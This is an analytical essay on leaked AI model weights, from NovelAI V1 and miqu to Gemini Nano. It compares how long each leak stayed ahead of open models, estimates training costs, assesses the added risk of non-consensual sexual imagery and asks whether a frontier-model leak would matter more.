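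Browsertech Digest predicted in 2024 that Google would probably publish Nano's weights if it opened the model to websites in the regular version of Chrome. Google opened the model to websites in Chrome 148 but kept the weights closed. Microsoft's Edge browser uses Phi-4-mini-instruct for the same purpose, whose weights anyone can download from Hugging Face.

*You can finally use the new Prompt API* reports that replies from Chrome's model often identify it as Gemma, and speculates that it might be Gemma 3n with some further training. Such replies are poor evidence, and the same article quotes others that identify it as Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Google's documentation, updated on 12 November 2026, still calls the model Gemini Nano. Google (2025) has confirmed only that this version, nano-v3, has the same architecture as Gemma 3n, which doesn't prove that the two share weights. The test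 that connected miqu to Llama 2 might show whether they do, if someone converted Chrome's file first.

The relationship is clearer for the next version, as *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026) states that Gemma 4 is the base model for Gemini Nano 4. Google published Gemma 4 in April 2026 under the Apache licence, which allows commercial use. The first phones with Nano 4, including the Pixel 11 and Samsung's Galaxy Z Flip8, came out around August (Li, 2026, *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*). Chrome may also move to the new model. In June, PiunikaWeb (2026) found a setting in Chrome Canary for running the browser's AI features on Gemma 4. Google has invited developers to test this, but its documentation does not say that the regular version of Chrome has switched.

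Someone who copied Nano 4 from a phone would therefore gain only what Google had added to Gemma 4, which they could already download. They could try to isolate those additions by subtracting Gemma 4's weights. Disguising the weights might not prevent this, because Zhou and colleagues' attack relies on this kind of public base model. But Google describes Nano 4 as a version of Gemma 4 optimised for Android devices, so the additions might be of little use on other hardware.

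## Did these leaks change who could do what?

Of the six leaked models, only NovelAI's V1 stayed ahead of every open alternative for most of a year. The other leads lasted twelve weeks at most, and Gemini Nano may never have had one.

| Model and date | How it got out | Best open-weight model that day | Lead time | What people built | Developer's response |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| NovelAI V1, October 2022 | Intruders copied a private code repository | Waifu Diffusion 1.3 | Probably 9–15 months | Anything V3, OrangeMix and many other anime models | Copyright notices, then official weights in 2024 |
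| SDXL 0.9, July 2023 | Probably someone with research access | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3 days (20 for businesses) | Little that anyone can trace | Takedown requests, then open access |
| miqu, January 2024 | An employee of a customer | Mixtral 8x7B | About 10–12 weeks | Midnight Miqu, Senku and enlarged versions | A request for credit |
| Gemini Nano, June 2024 | Users copied it from Chrome | Small Gemma and Llama 3 models | None shown | File conversions | None known |
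| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | A repository opened too early | Llama 3 70B or Qwen2-72B | 1 day | Nothing known | Release as planned |
| Illustrious XL v1.0, February 2025 | A group reposted a paid download | NoobAI-XL | At most about 5 weeks | Little that anyone can trace | A public appeal, then a free release |

Five of the six cases fit the view that leaks below the frontier hardly matter because an open release soon matches them, but four of the five are weak evidence for it. In three, the leaked model lost its lead only because its developer published it. Stability AI, Meta and OnomaAI had all planned to publish before the leak. The fourth, Gemini Nano, had no clear lead to lose. Miqu is the only case in which other companies' open models overtook a leaked model that its maker kept closed.

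NovelAI also kept its model closed, and its lead lasted at least three times as long as miqu's, most likely because far more money was going into general language models than into anime generators. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four important open-weight releases between December 2023 and July 2024, so anyone with a leaked language model could expect a strong free competitor within months. No large company was preparing to give away an anime generator in October 2022, so hobbyists had to wait for a better general image model and then for someone to adapt it.

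### The cost of training an equal model

Figures from other projects allow a rough estimate of what a model equal to V1 would have cost in late 2022.

Stable Diffusion, the most expensive part, was already free. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* reports that Stability AI's team trained it using about 150,000 hours on NVIDIA A100 chips. The pictures were also available in *Danbooru2021*, a public machine-learning dataset covering the tagged pictures uploaded to Danbooru up to the end of 2021, by which time the site's numbering had passed 5 million.

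The remaining cost was the further training on anime. Waifu Diffusion 1.3, the open rival that came out in the same week as the leak, provides one estimate of it. One of its developers, harubaru, wrote in *Waifu Diffusion 1.3 Release Notes* that the team trained Stable Diffusion ten times over on 680,000 pictures, more than twice the number in Kev's guide. This took about ten days on eight graphics cards and cost roughly $3,100. Ten passes make 6.8 million training examples, so the price was about $456 per million.

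NovelAI's own collection apparently held about 5.31 million pictures, and ten passes through it would make 53.1 million examples. Its pictures also had up to 1.5 times as many pixels as the 512 × 512 squares that are standard for Stable Diffusion. At Waifu Diffusion's price, a single training run would have cost about

53.1 × $456 × 1.5 ≈ $36,000.

A team with more efficient software could have paid much less. MosaicML, a company that specialised in cheap training, measured 128.2 pictures per second on eight A100 chips and charged about $2 per chip-hour. If those pictures were also 512 × 512, the same run would have taken

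53,100,000 × 1.5 ÷ (128.2 × 3,600) ≈ 173 hours,

or about 1,380 chip-hours, for a cost of roughly $2,800.

Developers need test runs to get such a model right. If those runs cost twice as much as the final one, computing would cost $8,000 to $110,000 in total. Paying three people $10,000 a month each for three months, the time NovelAI spent on the work, would add $90,000 and bring the total to **about $100,000 to $200,000**. The team size, the pay, the cost of the test runs and the number of passes are all guesses. With twenty passes, the number OnomaAI used for its first Illustrious model, the upper total would be about $310,000.

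A small company could afford any of these totals, and volunteers could have done the work without wages. The cost of training was also falling fast. According to *Import AI 328* (Clark, 2023), MosaicML first estimated that training Stable Diffusion from scratch would cost $160,000, and by May 2023 it had trained a decent version for under $50,000.

If an equal model was this cheap to make, money alone can't explain why none appeared for at least nine months. Lack of skill was part of the reason. In the weeks after the release of version 1.3, harubaru admitted that the team had left out a standard step, removing the description from some training examples so that the model learns to estimate noise without a prompt. He or she called the omission "very suboptimal" and had just added the step, along with code for using the second-to-last layer of the text encoder, as NovelAI did. The open project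 had therefore adopted one of NovelAI's main methods within weeks, but its next version still didn't win users over.

The leak may also have held back its open rivals. Hobbyists who might have tested Waifu Diffusion, paid for its computing or built on it already had NovelAI's weights for free. Without the leak, more of that effort would probably have gone into an open model, and a good one might have arrived sooner. The leak therefore probably sped up access to a good model by less than the full lead of 9 to 15 months.

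### Losing the developer's terms and filters

A leaked copy also frees its users from the developer's rules, though NovelAI had imposed few on its subscribers. The company mainly lost the ability to charge people and close their accounts.

People who wanted an image generator without restrictions already had one, because Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion six weeks before the NovelAI leak. It came with a list of banned uses and a filter for sexual content, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes such terms as effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model and notes that anyone who downloaded the system could easily switch off the filter.

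The lack of a licence mainly deterred companies, so the leaks helped hobbyists more. Companies had to wait for a licensed model even when the leaked one was better.

### What the leaked model added

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful method for judging such cases. It assesses the *marginal* risk of an open-weight model, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. The method also suits leaks, since a leaked model is as hard to monitor or recall as an openly released one.

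The framework for assessing the harm a model adds has six steps. The analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second and third steps are to establish how much of this harm already happens without the model and what defences exist. In the fourth, the analyst looks for evidence that the model adds to the harm. The fifth is to consider how easily society could defend itself against the added harm, and the last is to state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six were incomplete.

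Whether these leaks changed who could do what depends heavily on what they are compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow an analyst to compare open release with today's situation or with a more restricted release, such as an API. For NovelAI's V1, the company's paid website and the free Stable Diffusion family are both sensible comparisons.

Before the leak, someone who wanted to illustrate their own story with anime characters, a harmless use, could draw the pictures, pay an artist, subscribe to NovelAI or use Waifu Diffusion. The leaked model drew much better pictures than Waifu Diffusion, saved users NovelAI's subscription of $10 to $25 a month, and let them train and merge it, which the website did not. So people who could afford NovelAI gained mostly the freedom to modify the model, while people who couldn't afford it gained a clearly better tool, provided they had a suitable graphics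 card.

The economics paper *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) uses the leak as a natural experiment to study how cheap anime pictures affected the market for human artists' work. V1 could draw only anime, so the paper uses other styles of painting as a comparison group that the leak should not have affected. This design works well for measuring the effect of AI pictures in general, but less well for isolating the effect of the leak. NovelAI had added image generation to its website only three days earlier, and a buyer could have stopped hiring artists because of either that service or the leak.

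The harmful use is making sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The people who do this are mostly individuals and online groups with modest resources, and they target both celebrities and people they know. Much of the harm predates V1. Kapoor and colleagues mention Photoshop, face-swapping programs and a Telegram bot that people used to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Stable Diffusion made such images even easier to produce. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that 4chan users were making pornographic fakes of celebrities with it in August 2022, reportedly using a copy leaked before the model's release.

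The main defences work the same way whichever model made an image. Social media sites can remove it, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates takedowns across several sites.

Compared with NovelAI's website, V1 seems to have added considerably to this threat, because anyone with a copy could train it on photographs of a particular woman and pass the result to others without the company knowing. But it seems to have added much less to what people could already do with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which anyone could train in the same way. V1 was better at drawing bodies, but it drew them as anime, and a convincing fake has to look like a photograph.

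Merging models could have narrowed that difference. The explicit version of AbyssOrangeMix2 combined material from the leaked files with a photorealistic model, so some of what V1 learned from explicit drawings may have ended up in more realistic generators. A drawing can also humiliate the person it shows. The added risk was therefore probably small but not zero, and nobody has measured it.

Defending against the threat the leak added is no easier than defending against the original one. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, and Kapoor and colleagues conclude that preventing their spread is generally not feasible. They think it is feasible to act against models specially trained to make these images. The same applies to versions of V1 trained for that purpose.

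This approach can miss the effect of small additions that accumulate. Stable Diffusion, V1, Anything V3 and a long series of merges could each look like a minor step beyond the last, even if the whole series made abuse far easier. An analyst can guard against this by also comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date, such as July 2022. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

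### Studies of sexual imagery

Several studies have traced which models people use to make such pictures, and they point mainly to models that companies released on purpose.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) collected 4,216 working links to models from 4chan discussions about making fake nudes and from the guides shared there. The publishers of 1,451 of these models described them as sexually explicit, and most of the explicit models that targeted celebrities targeted women. Nearly two thirds of the LoRAs were for one of two openly released families of image models, SDXL (35.9%) or Flux (29.5%).

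*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) looked for models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, and also found that most were LoRAs. When the paper was written, Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, so people who wanted to train a LoRA could easily get a legal base model.

None of this evidence shows what share of the harm NovelAI's leak caused. Model-sharing sites usually label descendants of V1 as "Stable Diffusion 1.5" because they have the same architecture, so some of the remaining LoRAs may be for models with leaked ancestors. The studies also came out years after the leak, when many people had moved to newer models. A similar study in early 2023 might have found a larger role for V1, but researchers would still have had to work out how many people would have made much the same pictures with something else.

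Some evidence suggests that people would have found similar tools without the leaks. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 75% of the requests for resources on 4chan sought tools for generating images independently. Mentions of such resources also jumped two months after Civitai removed its models of real people, which suggests that users went elsewhere. The timing could be a coincidence, but if people switch sources this readily, removing a single leaked model would have prevented little.

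### The leaks nobody hears about

Six cases are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a fair sample. Someone made each of these models public, usually on a website where thousands of people could see it. A thief who wants a model for private use has good reason to keep the theft secret, and a company that discovers it may also keep it secret. The known cases therefore provide evidence mainly about leaks by people who wanted to share the models, and almost none about theft for private advantage.

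Midnight Miqu's thousands of monthly downloads show interest in the model, but they don't show that anyone used it for something a legal model couldn't do. Gemini Nano's few dozen likes don't rule out such a use, because one skilled person can do a lot with an unpopular model. A survey asking users what they had made and what they would have used instead would be better evidence, but none is publicly known for these six models.

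### Would a frontier leak be different?

RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights covers a much wider range of possible thieves than the six cases do. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals after money to well-funded nation-state operations, and the report defines five corresponding levels of security.

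Hardly any of the six leaks required much skill, and only NovelAI's involved a break-in. Frontier developers usually keep their weights on a few guarded computers, so a thief would need more skill or an insider's help. Someone who put in that effort would be less likely to post the weights on 4chan.

The value of a stolen frontier model depends first on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high as an open model to the day the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 4 November 2026, matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

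This lag is roughly how long a leak would have kept people ahead of open models. If someone had leaked Fable 5.1 on the day it came out, that would have been 64 days. Some other major open releases lagged by 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 95 days (Kimi K3) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1). Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Ergo's score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the general gap at about 4.4 months, close to Epoch AI's four-month average.

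Mozilla used data on how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every *d* months for closed models, and open models are *g* months behind, a leaked frontier model can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(*g*/*d*).

With Mozilla's figures of *g* = 4.4 and *d* = 5.5, the factor is 1.74. If the leaked model succeeded half the time on tasks of 12 hours, the best open model would do as well on tasks of about 7 hours. With a gap of one month the factor would be only 1.13, and with a gap of a year it would be 4.5. The leaked copy also stops improving, while Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. At that rate, open models would catch up in 3.9 × 0.8 ≈ 3.1 months.

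These averages can hide a longer lead in one area. NovelAI's model stayed ahead for so long because few others were working on the same thing, and a frontier model might similarly stay ahead in some dangerous skill that open models lack or that their developers deliberately leave out. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap about twice as long on tests with private questions as on public ones, so the true lead may be longer than public scores suggest. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models before they release anything, so someone who stole an unreleased model would gain that extra time too.

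A three-month lead over open models can also be long enough to do harm, because a criminal who breaks into a hospital's computers may need only days. For ordinary purposes, people can already use the leading models through a website or API, so a leaked copy would give them little that they couldn't buy. It would matter most for requests that the developer's safeguards block. For those, people would gain the frontier model's full advantage over the best open one, and nobody would be monitoring their use.

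Only people with enough hardware could use a leaked frontier model directly. Most frontier developers don't disclose the size of their models, but suppose one has 4 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights would take up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At MosaicML's old price of $2 per chip-hour, running those chips would cost $50 an hour, or about $36,000 for a month of continuous use. By comparison, NovelAI's model ran on one gaming card, and miqu could run on two.

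That cost would exclude most of the hobbyists who benefited from the earlier leaks, but not a company, a well-organised criminal group or a government. One group with the hardware could also sell access to many people without it, as hosting companies have done openly with models built from miqu. A service selling access to a stolen frontier model would attract lawyers and police much faster, so it would probably have to operate in secret or from a country that tolerated it.

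Governments might gain the most, since they could use the model in secret and continue training it on their own computers. Their gain would depend on the best model they already had access to. If a country's own companies were only two months behind the frontier, the theft would save its government about two months. A country with no strong developers could download the best open-weight model, so its government would gain only the difference between that model and the stolen one.
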